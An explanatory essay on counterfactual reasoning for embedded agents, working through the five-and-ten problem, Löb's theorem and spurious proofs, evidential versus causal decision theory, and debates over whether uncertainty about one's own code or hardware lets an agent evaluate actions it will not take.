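# Counterfactual reasoning for embedded agents that are uncertain about their own source code and hardware

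## Why an agent that knows itself has trouble considering other actions

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People and robots are embedded agents, and so is a program running on a computer that someone could unplug. Most of the mathematics of rational choice instead describes a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it.

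To compare its options, an agent needs to estimate what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it will not take. Such an estimate is called an action counterfactual. A dualistic agent can form action counterfactuals with almost no extra work. An embedded agent, however, can come to know which action it will take. It then knows that it will not take the others, and ordinary logic and probability theory allow it to believe nearly anything about what would happen if it did.

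One proposed remedy appeals to the claim that a physical agent can't be certain of its own code or the hardware that runs it, so it never gives any option probability zero. Whether this works depends on exactly what goes wrong when an agent is certain of both.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two characters to explain the two kinds of agent. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can model the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may press a button to find out, but he never has to think about himself. To work out what a different button would do, he gives the function a different input.

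Emmy is part of her environment. She has no controller and no function, and her choice of action is one more fact about that environment. Since she ends up taking only one action, it isn't obvious what it means for that action to be better than the rest. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of all of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and the world may contain copies of her or other agents who can predict her.

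Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is a precise version of Alexei. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, with more weight on environments that short programs generate, and at each step it picks the action with the highest expected total of future reward. In the formula, actions are inputs to the environment program, so running the program with a different action always shows what that action would do in that environment. But AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

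### The five-and-ten problem

Emmy's difficulty arises even in a very small example. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10.

The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes informally how this can go wrong. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows that it always takes the most money. It supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must then be more than $10, and so takes the $5. No person would make this mistake, but writing a formal decision rule that avoids it is harder than it looks.

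Take the most common rule first. An agent that works by Bayesian conditioning values an action by asking how likely each result is, given that it takes the action. Let A be the event that the agent takes the $10 and B the event that it ends up with ten dollars. Then

P(B|A) = P(B & A) / P(A).

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. If A is taking the $10 and B is a possible outcome, then P(A) = 0. B & A cannot be more probable than A, so P(B & A) = 0 as well, and P(B|A) = P(B & A)/P(A) is 0/0, which is undefined. The product rule doesn't determine P(B|A) either, because any value satisfies P(B|A) × 0 = 0. The agent could therefore expect to get ten dollars from taking the $10, or nothing, without violating the rules of probability.

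Standard Bayesian models give probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program outputs on a known input. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and what it has observed is therefore certain of its action before choosing it. Real agents do not see all the consequences of what they know. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this means they are not guaranteed to have the problem, but a realistic agent may still have it if it works out its own action.

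A programmer could catch the division by zero and treat it as an error. The failure from Löb's theorem is harder to detect because the program doesn't crash, and the agent follows a valid argument to take the smaller bill.

### Löb's theorem

Take a formal theory strong enough to express statements about its own proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "P is provable in the theory". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is this: if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. In symbols,

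□(□P → P) → □P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that Peano Arithmetic can prove the premise, □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), only when it already proves P. This may seem surprising, since the premise means only that P is true if the theory proves it, which seems like something a theory should be able to prove for every P, and everything that Peano Arithmetic proves about the numbers is true.

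Löb's theorem limits what a theory can establish about itself, and this creates a problem for an agent that acts on proofs. If finding a proof of P would lead the agent to act in a way that makes P true, then "if P is provable, then P" holds because of the agent's design, and the agent can check this by reading its own code. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable. Patrick LaVictoire gives this as the reason an AI research institute keeps citing a theorem from 1955. In the introduction reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he says the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

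### The proof that takes the $5

Demski and Garrabrant's example has two short programs. The universe program U() returns 10 if the agent's output A() is 10, and 5 if A() is 5. The agent program A() spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. A standard trick called quining lets each program refer to its own source code and the other's.

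This looks like a cautious design. The agent takes the $10 unless it has a proof that the $5 is better, and surely no such proof exists. But let P stand for the statement

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, sets out the argument in six lines, which come to the following.

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5
2. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0)
3. □P → A() = 5
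4. □P → P
5. P
6. A() = 5

Line 1 comes from reading the universe's code: if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs 5.

Line 2 introduces the absurd claim about the $10. The agent outputs only one number, so if it outputs 5, "A() = 10" is false. In that case, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true, because in classical logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false.

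Line 3 follows from the agent's code. P has exactly the form that the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. If P has a proof, the agent will find it, note that 5 is greater than 0, and return 5. The agent's search has a time limit, so the proof must be short enough to find before time runs out, which is why the result is about an agent that searches long enough. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length covers the details.

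Line 4 follows from the first three. Suppose P is provable. By line 3, the agent outputs 5. By line 1, the first half of P holds, and by line 2, so does the second half. So if P is provable, P is true.

Line 5 is Löb's theorem. The agent's theory has just proved □P → P, so it proves P.

Line 6 follows because P now has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is correct. The agent does take the $5, the universe does output 5, and the statement that taking the $10 yields $0 is true in classical logic because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Extra computation can make the agent do worse, since an agent with very little time might run out before it found the proof and take the $10 by default.

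*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, another forum post, strips the argument down further. Imagine a choice between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100, and an agent with the rule "if I can prove that I will choose death, I choose death; otherwise I drink coffee". A proof that it will choose death makes it choose death, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the agent dies. Put this way, the flaw in the design is easy to see: a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent has the same flaw in disguise. Its rule mentions only amounts of money, but a proof that it will take the $5 is enough to produce the ranking that it acts on. (The chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once, attacks the problem at this point.)

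### What the proof needs from the agent's design

This agent treats the two bills differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of doing so, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier web version of the same material, a reader, Jozdien, asked why one couldn't equally prove that the $10 yields $10 and the $5 yields nothing. Demski replied that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. If the roles of the two bills were reversed, the same argument would make the agent take the $10.

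Eigil Rischel, in the same thread, showed where the mirror-image argument fails for the agent as written. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that favours the $5, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. A proof that favours the $10 is therefore not enough for the agent to conclude that it will take the $10, because it would also have to rule out a proof that favours the $5. To do that, it would have to know that its theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

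Benja Fallenstein, whom others credit with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs, thought a default action was close to what a realistic agent would need. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, starts with an agent that is immune to the danger. It takes an action only after proving that the action achieves some fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. The agent really does take that action, so the "if" half of what it proved is true and the proof has some content. An agent that maximizes compares every action with every other, so it must also prove something about actions it won't take, and there the "if" half is false. A realistic agent would plausibly face the same problem, even though it can seldom prove that an action is optimal. It would keep a fallback option and leave it only for something provably better,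 so it would need a proof about the fallback too. With $10 as the fallback, this is the same agent that takes the $5.

The agent could instead have no default action. It would search for any proof of what both actions yield, and take the action that yields more according to the first proof it finds. Its choice would then depend on the order of the search. If the agent tries short proofs first, it does well in the simple universe, because a short proof from the definition of U() shows that A() = 5 leads to 5 and A() = 10 leads to 10. The agent finds this legitimate proof early and takes the $10.

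Whether the agent finds the right proof first depends on how simple its universe is. Vladimir Slepnev showed why in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal under which an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best in advance). In his example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. Suppose the branch that pays 10 also contains a long, irrelevant computation. A legitimate proof that this branch is better has to work through the computation, so it gets longer. A spurious proof only shows that the agent will not take the branch, which makes any claim about what happens there vacuously true. Its length stays about the same, so it can become much shorter than the legitimate proof if the universe is hard enough to predict. Slepnev adds that if the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the agent may choose correctly, but still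 for a spurious reason.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to line 3. Even if P has a proof, the agent may find a contrary proof first, stop, and take the $10, so it cannot establish that "if P is provable, the agent takes the $5". This objection fails against the agent with a default, because proofs in favour of the $10 do not stop that agent's search, and one proof in favour of the $5 is enough to make it take the $5. The objection has some force against the agent that acts on the first ranking it proves. Demski and Garrabrant give a derivation for the agent with a default, but for this one they only assert that the shortest proof will be spurious in a complicated universe. Slepnev's construction avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a malicious proof searcher, built to look for a proof of one particular bad statement and pass it to the agent. He worries that people could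 build something similar by accident, for instance by having the searcher start with whichever actions seem likely to have short proofs. Demski adds in the thread that people who write theorem provers usually think of proofs as fixed objects to search through, and don't ask whether the order of the search will affect which statements are true.

So the result that the agent always takes the $5 if it searches long enough applies only to the design with the default. In other designs, the spurious proof is a risk, and how large a risk depends on how the agent searches for proofs.

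### Spurious counterfactuals

A spurious counterfactual is an estimate of an action's value that is too low and persists because it stops the agent from taking the action. The proof that taking the $10 yields nothing is an extreme example, because the agent's belief in it helps make it true. Usually, the estimate persists just because the agent avoids the action and so never gets the evidence that would correct it.

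The five-and-ten problem can also arise in agents that use probabilities instead of searching for proofs, which matters because practical AI has largely abandoned logic in favour of statistical methods. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market, in which simple programs ("traders") bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Garrabrant's agent looks up the market's estimate of its payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $5 will pay $5 and that taking the $10 will pay less. Each bet is void unless the agent takes the action it concerns. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's first bet comes out right and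 its second is void. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets in every later round.

A commenter under the post questioned whether a single trader would ever hold most of the wealth. The reply was that logical inductors are hard to analyse exactly, so researchers resort to something like a worst case. The example shows that experience alone will not correct such an agent, because the only experience that could do so comes from an action it never takes. It doesn't show how often such an agent would go wrong.

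In the proof-based version, the agent can prove that it will take the $5, so its own theory refutes the supposition that it takes the $10, just as it would refute the supposition that 2 + 2 is 3. Such suppositions differ from one like the sun going out, which is false but coherent. Demski and Garrabrant call them counterlogicals and note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover them.

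### Evidence and causes

Philosophers had two rival accounts of how to evaluate an action long before research on proof-searching agents. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action that gives the best expected outcome when the action is treated as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the action that would cause the best expected outcome, treating the action as an intervention from outside. According to a problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare, a causal decision theorist weights any state of the world that is causally independent of the action by its unconditional probability, even if the action is evidence about that state.

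CDT and EDT agents choose differently in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of one program, with the same experiences, sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $4 and its twin gets nothing. A CDT agent assigns some probability q to its twin's cooperating and holds q fixed, because its own choice can't affect its twin's. Cooperating is then worth 3q dollars on average and defecting 1 + 3q, so it defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin does. It expects $3 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Demski and Garrabrant leave the dispute open. They ask whether Emmy should act as though her decision controls both robots, and observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary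 around "yourself".

Neither evidential decision theory (EDT) nor causal decision theory (CDT) solves the five-and-ten problem. EDT ranks actions by conditional expectations, which become 0/0 for any action the agent is certain it won't take. CDT avoids dividing by the probability of the action, but it requires specifying which part of the world to intervene on and what to hold fixed. This takes a boundary between agent and environment, which Alexei has and Emmy lacks. Demski grants in the discussion thread that the problem is already solved for an agent that can separate itself from its environment and reason only about the environment. The aim is to solve it without such a boundary.

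People seem able to consider actions they won't take. If someone about to take the $10 is asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may give a silly answer, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm because the prediction is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent makes equally absurd predictions about the better one. Ian Televan, a commenter, suggested that when he imagines choosing the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he never would. Demski agreed that many people probably do this, and said the problem is to formalize such blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

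Televan also doubted that the example showed anything, since the program never computes which action is best. Demski answered that a programmer who hadn't heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent, and that someone had once seriously proposed something like it. But the larger claim of *Embedded Agency* doesn't depend on anyone building this program. Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried about future machines running into problems by inferring their own actions. They discuss the possibility because it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, one that remains even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger amount of money.

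## The argument that no agent can be certain of its own action

The five-and-ten agent went wrong because it could prove what it would do. Demski and Garrabrant note that people often propose that a physical machine avoids this problem because it can't know its hardware perfectly, even if it knows its source code perfectly, so it is always somewhat uncertain about its action. They reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help, and give the example of an agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits.

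A reader of the full text of *Embedded Agency* commented that even this proposal assumes too much self-knowledge. The reader asked how Emmy could know her source code perfectly, or even be certain that she is a computing device, in the sense of doing only what a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) could do. Such certainty seemed dogmatic to the reader. Without it, Emmy can't firmly classify taking the $10 as an error, so she has a reason to keep looking and will find that taking the $10 gets her $10.

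"Error" could mean a bad choice or a malfunction, and either way it helps the reader to extend the doubt from hardware to code. If Emmy doubts only her hardware, she could take an action her code doesn't choose only by malfunctioning. If she also doubts her code, she might take the $10 simply because she is a program that takes the $10.

The comment is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it depends on five premises:

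1. Certainty about one's own implementation is unwarranted.
2. So every action has positive probability.
3. So the expected value of each action, given that the agent takes it, is defined.
4. So that value is roughly right.
5. So the agent investigates an action that looks bad, or tries it.

### From doubt to a defined value

Premise 1 is about implementation uncertainty, which means an agent is unsure which program it is or whether its hardware runs that program correctly. Emmy learns about her code through sensors and memory that can fail, and any test of her hardware has to run on that same hardware.

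The premise is also supported by regularity, the principle that anything possible has positive probability. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), by Alan Hájek, lists Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis among those who have proposed versions of the principle, though Hájek himself rejects it. Regularity is appealing for an agent that learns by Bayesian conditioning. If Emmy starts out giving probability zero to being any program but one, a printout that shows different code can't change her mind, and she will have to conclude that it is a misprint.

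Premise 2 needs more than this. Write h for a hypothesis about Emmy's implementation. The probability that she takes action a is

P(a) = Σ_h P(h)·P(a|h),

which is positive only if some hypothesis with positive probability gives a some chance. If Emmy is torn between two programs and both of them always take the $5, her doubt leaves the $10 at probability zero. To reach every action, the doubt has to be broad enough to include programs she hasn't thought of, or faults that could send any signal to her arm. There is also a limit that no amount of doubt removes. An agent that picks a steering angle from a continuous range can't give every angle positive probability, since the total would exceed 1. With two banknotes, this problem doesn't arise.

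Premise 3 is arithmetic. The ratio P(B & A)/P(A) has a value whenever P(A) is above zero, however small, so the 0/0 disappears. But Hájek has long argued that this ratio is the wrong definition of conditional probability. He points out that the probability of G given G should be 1 even if G has not been assigned a probability. An agent that treated conditional probabilities as basic could likewise have a definite expectation for an action it gave probability zero. Uncertainty is therefore only one way to get a defined value, and a defined value may not be sensible.

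### Whether a deliberating agent can have such probabilities

Some philosophers would reject premise 2 for a different reason. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent cannot rationally assign probabilities to its own options while it is deciding what to do. Following Levi, philosophers usually summarize this claim by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. Other people may assign probabilities to the choice, and so may the agent before or after deliberating. Spohn thought almost anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for "things which are under his control".

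If they are right, taking the $10 has no probability, not even zero, while Emmy deliberates. This would undercut the proposed remedy but also remove part of the problem, because Emmy couldn't be certain that she would take the $5.

Hájek replies that someone who is deliberating is uncertain what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. A diner choosing a drink can surely judge that they are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. The view he opposes also implies that the diner's probabilities vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends, without evidence to explain either change.

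His case of mistaken identity is closer to Emmy's situation. In it, you are studying two agents and are 99.9% sure which one you are. If you assign probabilities to the choices of the one you actually are, you break the rule, and you may have no way to tell. The only way to be sure of obeying the rule is to assign no probabilities to either agent's choices. Emmy would be in this position whenever she examined a program that might be her own.

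The gaps in an agent's probabilities spread beyond its own actions. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying while he decides whether to go. If he believes that his twin will choose as he does, he can't have one for his twin's choice either. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist with that belief would therefore have no value for q, the probability that the twin cooperates, which is needed for the calculation.

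Yang Liu and Huw Price, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), answer that such gaps are ordinary. Their example is a detective, Marple, who is 75% sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence. While she is thinking it over, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, and nobody can yet report another figure. Anything she infers from the butler's guilt is unsettled too. Liu and Price regard deliberation as the same kind of updating, applied to what one will do oneself. They also think that much of the dispute is verbal, since one could equally say that Marple keeps her old 75% and marks it as under review. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) similarly finds that the claim holds in a model of credence derived from Frank Ramsey and fails in a trivial extension of that model.

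The verbal diagnosis seems right for a program. A programmer can store a number for the probability that the agent takes the $10 and have the agent calculate with it, and the agent will behave the same way whether or not anyone calls the number a credence. Hájek's point about spreading gaps is also stronger for embedded agents than for diners. Emmy's action is a physical event, so a gap in her probabilities for it would spread to her probabilities for where her arm will be and how much charge her battery will have left. She could hardly plan without estimates of these.

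This reply doesn't address a narrower view. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the claim and the best argument for it. As she introduces it, the claim is that it is not rational for a deliberating agent to take account of evidence about what it is likely to do. An agent could have a probability for taking the $10 and still be wrong to use it as a reason. The five-and-ten agent made a mistake of this sort when it acted on a proof that depended on its taking the $5.

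*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker claim that would help Emmy. If an agent is free to choose, its action can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it decides without randomness. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who does the opposite of whatever prediction they are told, so that nobody can tell them a correct one. An agent that predicts itself also receives the prediction, so an agent with this habit couldn't hold a correct prediction of its own action however well it knew its code. This supports uncertainty about one's own action without relying on premise 1, but only for agents that respond to their own predictions in this way.

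### Four sources of uncertainty about one's own action

Emmy might be unsure what she will do for four quite different reasons.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Emmy may know her program and her input but not yet have worked out the output, and more thinking removes this uncertainty. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Vladimir Nesov adds that an agent that examines its algorithm and gets the answer "$5" usually doesn't know whether that reasoning describes the actual situation or an impossible one. The agent can still respond by taking the $10, in which case the situation where the examination gave the answer "$5" was never actual.

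More thinking doesn't resolve an agent's doubt about which program it is. Emmy may know exactly what programs A and B do without knowing which she is, so she needs evidence, such as a reading of her own memory or a record of her past behaviour. Shmi, a commenter in the same thread, argued that an agent that took a different action would have to be a different algorithm, and so "would not be you, not exactly". Shmi concluded that an agent that knows it takes the $10 has nothing further to consider, but accepted that an agent that doesn't yet know could sensibly examine which of the two algorithms it is.

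A hardware fault is a physical event that makes a machine deviate from its program. Emmy can therefore know her program and its output with certainty and still be unsure what her arm will do. Better components and repeated checks make faults rarer, but she can't rule them out by reading the code.

The agent's program may also randomize deliberately, in which case the agent really does take each action at some rate. Gurkenglas, another commenter, suggested using this against the spurious proof by having the agent choose probabilities instead of actions and never give either bill probability zero. Suppose the agent proves, spuriously, that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε, and expects 5 − 5ε. In fact it gets 5 + 5ε on average. The supposed theorem is false, and the agent's behaviour no longer makes it true.

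Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration, not just of uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the $10. He said uncertainty alone would be worse because it would not be justified. If the code never takes the $10, an agent that assigns a 1% chance to taking it is mistaken. The reader who doubted Emmy's self-knowledge could answer that some doubt about one's code is always justified. But the justified amount may be very small, and such doubt doesn't make the agent take the $10 at any particular rate.

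Gurkenglas then proposed making ε infinitesimal, so that the agent never explores but still avoids dividing by zero. In Garrabrant's view, this amounts to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they don't affect the rest of the world. Conditioning on those bits is like changing the agent's action from outside, which is how causal decision theory (CDT) treats an action. The method assumes a kind of boundary between agent and environment that Emmy doesn't have.

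### Which explanation the estimate depends on

Now let h range over explanations of why the agent took action a. The expected value of the action is

E[U|a] = Σ_h P(h|a)·E[U|a,h].

Each term is what the agent expects to get if it took a for reason h, weighted by the probability of that reason given a. By Bayes' rule, P(h|a) = P(h)·P(a|h)/P(a). These weights depend only on how likely the reasons are relative to each other. Making every reason a thousand times less likely leaves them unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor.

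Suppose Emmy expects to take the $5 but sees four ways she might take the $10 instead. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Why she would take the $10 | Chance that this happens | What she would get |
|---|---|---|
| Her unfinished calculation comes out in favour of the $10 | 1 in 100 | $10 |
| Her randomizer picks the $10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 |
| She is a different program, which takes the $10 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 |
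| A fault moves her arm and does other damage | 1 in 1,000,000 | −$100 |

Given that she takes the $10, Emmy expects about $9.99, because the fault has less than one ten-thousandth of the weight. If she then finishes the calculation and finds that it favours the $5, the first row drops out and her estimate falls to $9.90. Learning that she has no randomizer lowers it to $8.91. Once she also confirms which program she is, only the fault remains, and her estimate falls to −$100 even though nothing about the banknote has changed.

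At every stage, the $10 has positive probability and its value is defined, so premise 3 holds. Premise 4 fails at the last stage, and the failure is stable. If Emmy acts on her estimates, she takes the $10 when she values it at $9.99, so she was wrong to expect to take the $5. When she values it at −$100, she takes the $5, as she expected. Her accurate picture of herself and her bad estimate of the $10 then support each other, so she has a spurious counterfactual without having given anything probability zero.

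The result depends on the last column. If the fault moved her arm to the other bill without doing further harm, the payoff in that row would also be $10, and her estimate would stay correct no matter how well she knew herself. Premise 4 therefore needs separate justification. Either the payoff must be the same whatever the reason for the action, or the explanations with most of the weight must resemble the agent taking the action because it is good.

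Estimates can be too high for the same reason. One forum post describes a sensible professor who considers slashing the tyres of his own car. He knows he wouldn't do this without a good reason, so if he supposes that he did it, he infers that he had one, perhaps that he badly needed an excuse to miss an appointment. The action then looks worthwhile, though in his actual situation it would only ruin a set of tyres.

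An action's payoff can even depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Garrabrant's example is matching pennies against a predictor called Omega, who knows your probability of playing heads but not your randomizer's outcome. You win if the two coins match. Omega plays heads if your probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. If you play heads 1% of the time, Omega always plays heads, so heads wins every time you play it. If you conclude that heads is the better move and start playing it 99% of the time, Omega switches to tails and heads loses every time. Your estimate of the payoff was correct when you rarely played heads, but it didn't predict the payoff of playing heads often.

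### From an estimate to a reason to look

Even an accurate estimate wouldn't establish premise 5. If Emmy values the $10 at about $10, she takes it and has nothing to investigate. Investigation is useful when the estimate is wrong, which is when premise 4 has failed, so the reason for investigating can't come from premise 4. The reader's comment puts the steps in the other order. Emmy is unsure, so she keeps looking, and only then finds out what the $10 pays.

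Emmy has a reason to keep looking only if she expects to gain more from checking than it costs. Suppose that she is about to take the $5 and can first check what the $10 pays. The check costs c dollars, and she gives probability q to its showing that she would get $10. If it does, she switches and gains $5. Otherwise she takes the $5 as planned. Her average gain from checking is 5q − c dollars, so she should check only if q is greater than c/5. If the check costs one cent, q has to exceed 1 in 500. Because Emmy can't firmly classify the $10 as an error, q is above zero, but it may still be below c/5. In the five-and-ten problem, where the whole universe is two lines of code, checking costs almost nothing and the reader's conclusion is plausible. In a world that is expensive to study, a small q may not justify the check.

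Also, q is not the same as the probability that Emmy takes the $10. Doubt about her implementation can make her unsure what she will do, but it gives her no reason to look unless she is also unsure what she would get. At the last stage of the example, she may be quite sure that the bill is worth $10. She expects to lose $100 because she thinks she would take it only if something had broken, and looking harder at the bill won't change that.

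## Agents that search for proofs and allow for faults

The five-and-ten agent acts on a proof rather than weighing explanations of its own behaviour. The proof that leads it to take the $5 works only because the agent is certain not to take the $10, so removing that certainty might prevent the mistake. In the 2018 comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas argued that an inconsequential grain of uncertainty would be enough, and Garrabrant tried to find a case where the proposal would fail.

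### A false theorem that refutes itself

Gurkenglas's agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, which can come within ε of 0 or 1 but never reach either. It assumes that its expected payoff is a linear function of p,

U(p) = a(1 − p) + bp,

where a is the payoff from the $5 and b the payoff from the $10. It searches for a proof that U is some particular function of this form and then picks the best p it can. If b is larger, that is 1 − ε. If a is larger, it is ε.

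In the true function, a = 5 and b = 10. The spurious proof would give a = 5 and b = 0, but an agent that acted on it would still take the $10 at rate ε and get more than the proof implied. Löb's theorem requires the step "if this is provable, it is true", which therefore fails.

This rules out one false theorem, but Garrabrant asked what it would mean to prove that U is a particular linear function at all. Suppose the agent proves that p is 1/2 and that its payoff is 7.5. This result fits both the constant function 7.5 and the true function, because many lines pass through a single point and the agent only ever chooses one value of p.

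The gap allows spurious proofs again. Let ε be 0.01, and take the false function on which the $5 pays about 5.10 and the $10 pays nothing. If the agent believed this function was correct, it would set p = 0.01 and expect 0.99 × 5.10, or about 5.05. Its actual expected payoff would be 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10, which is also 5.05. If "U is this function" means only that the function gives the right payoff at the p the agent picks, then proving that statement could make it true, as before.

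To rule this function out, the agent has to notice that the function is wrong at some other value of p. At p = 1/2, for example, the function gives 2.55, but the true payoff is 7.50. Since the agent doesn't choose p = 1/2, this is a claim about what would happen if it did, and the proof was meant to establish that kind of claim. Garrabrant said that the function isn't defined until one has carved up the universe so that one can swap in different actions and see what happens.

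### Doubt that matches no real chance

If ε is an ordinary number such as 0.01, the agent will sometimes explore. Garrabrant pointed out that an agent that cannot be reset will eventually do something irreversible while exploring, such as shutting itself off. Gurkenglas's ε avoids this because it is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive real number, and an event with that probability never happens.

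Gurkenglas also described how to build such an agent. Before it acts, it inspects a "ceremonial Boltzmann Bit", which always has the value "discard the ε", but the agent reasons as if the bit had a chance ε of flipping. An agent that could edit its own code might notice that inspecting the bit accomplishes nothing. But it would also see that its counterfactual reasoning would crash without the bit, so it would leave the bit in place.

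Garrabrant's objection that bare uncertainty wouldn't be justified applies to this bit, because it is designed never to flip. Using a real memory cell would make the doubt justified, since real cells occasionally flip. But ε would then be an ordinary number again, and the agent would have to consider what else tends to happen when memory cells flip.

His other complaint, that a private bit introduces a boundary between agent and environment, also applies to learning from simulations. An agent could explore very rarely and learn the rest from simulated worlds in which its random bits came out differently. Garrabrant accepted that this would work if the environment didn't also learn from those worlds. If it does, it can punish the agent in one world for what it did in another, and the agent can no longer judge its actions just by which world went best. An embedded agent can't safely assume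 that its environment doesn't do this, because the environment may contain other agents that model it.

The assumption of linearity fails in matching pennies against Omega. Omega plays heads if your probability p of playing heads is below one half and tails otherwise, so your chance of winning is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to one half at p = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. An agent that knew only the rising part and assumed the line continued would expect to win every time at p = 1, when it would actually never win.

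Gurkenglas answered by enlarging the set of actions so that, for every p, "play heads with probability p" is a separate action. The payoff is then linear in the agent's chosen mixture of these actions, and the agent finds the correct solution, p = 1/2. Garrabrant agreed with the solution but objected that the proposal assumes linearity, which the agent should instead observe. To know which quantity the payoff is linear in, the agent must already know that Omega responds to p and not to the coin. In Garrabrant's view, an agent tells these situations apart by the same method it uses to decide how far it controls Omega's prediction, and the proposal leaves that method out.

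### The twin and the consistency checker

In Garrabrant's last example, the trouble comes from outside the agent. You and a twin with identical source code each face the five-and-ten problem. A consistency checker compares your actions, and if they differ, you both get nothing.

The agent can prove that it and its twin do the same thing, which makes its payoff 5 + 5p. If it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, then taking the $10 causes a mismatch, and its payoff is 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas's agent ignores proofs about its own action, on the grounds that there is always a chance it will do otherwise, but it accepts proofs about its twin's. It therefore has two contradictory payoff functions. The proposal had no rule for this case, so Garrabrant supposed that the agent defaults to the $5. A proof that both twins take the $5 would then lead both to take it. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists,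 so the twins get $5 each when they could have had $10 each.

In this example, an advantage of proof search becomes a weakness. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends searching for proofs about the whole environment so that nobody has to specify where the agent is in it. It relies on the proofs to identify all the copies and variants of the agent. A safeguard that covers only the agent's own action does nothing about those copies.

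Gurkenglas replied that the twin has a Boltzmann Bit too. The agent therefore can't prove what its twin will do, or that they will match. If each takes the $10 with probability 1 − ε, they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and the expected payoff is 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is practically $10.

The exchange stops there, but this answer depends on several assumptions about where faults can occur. The two bits have to flip independently, because twins whose bits always flipped together would always match. The consistency checker has to work perfectly. Most importantly, the only uncertain component is a bit that the twin consults after it has finished reasoning. The bit makes the twin's final action uncertain but leaves its reasoning as predictable as it would be without the bit.

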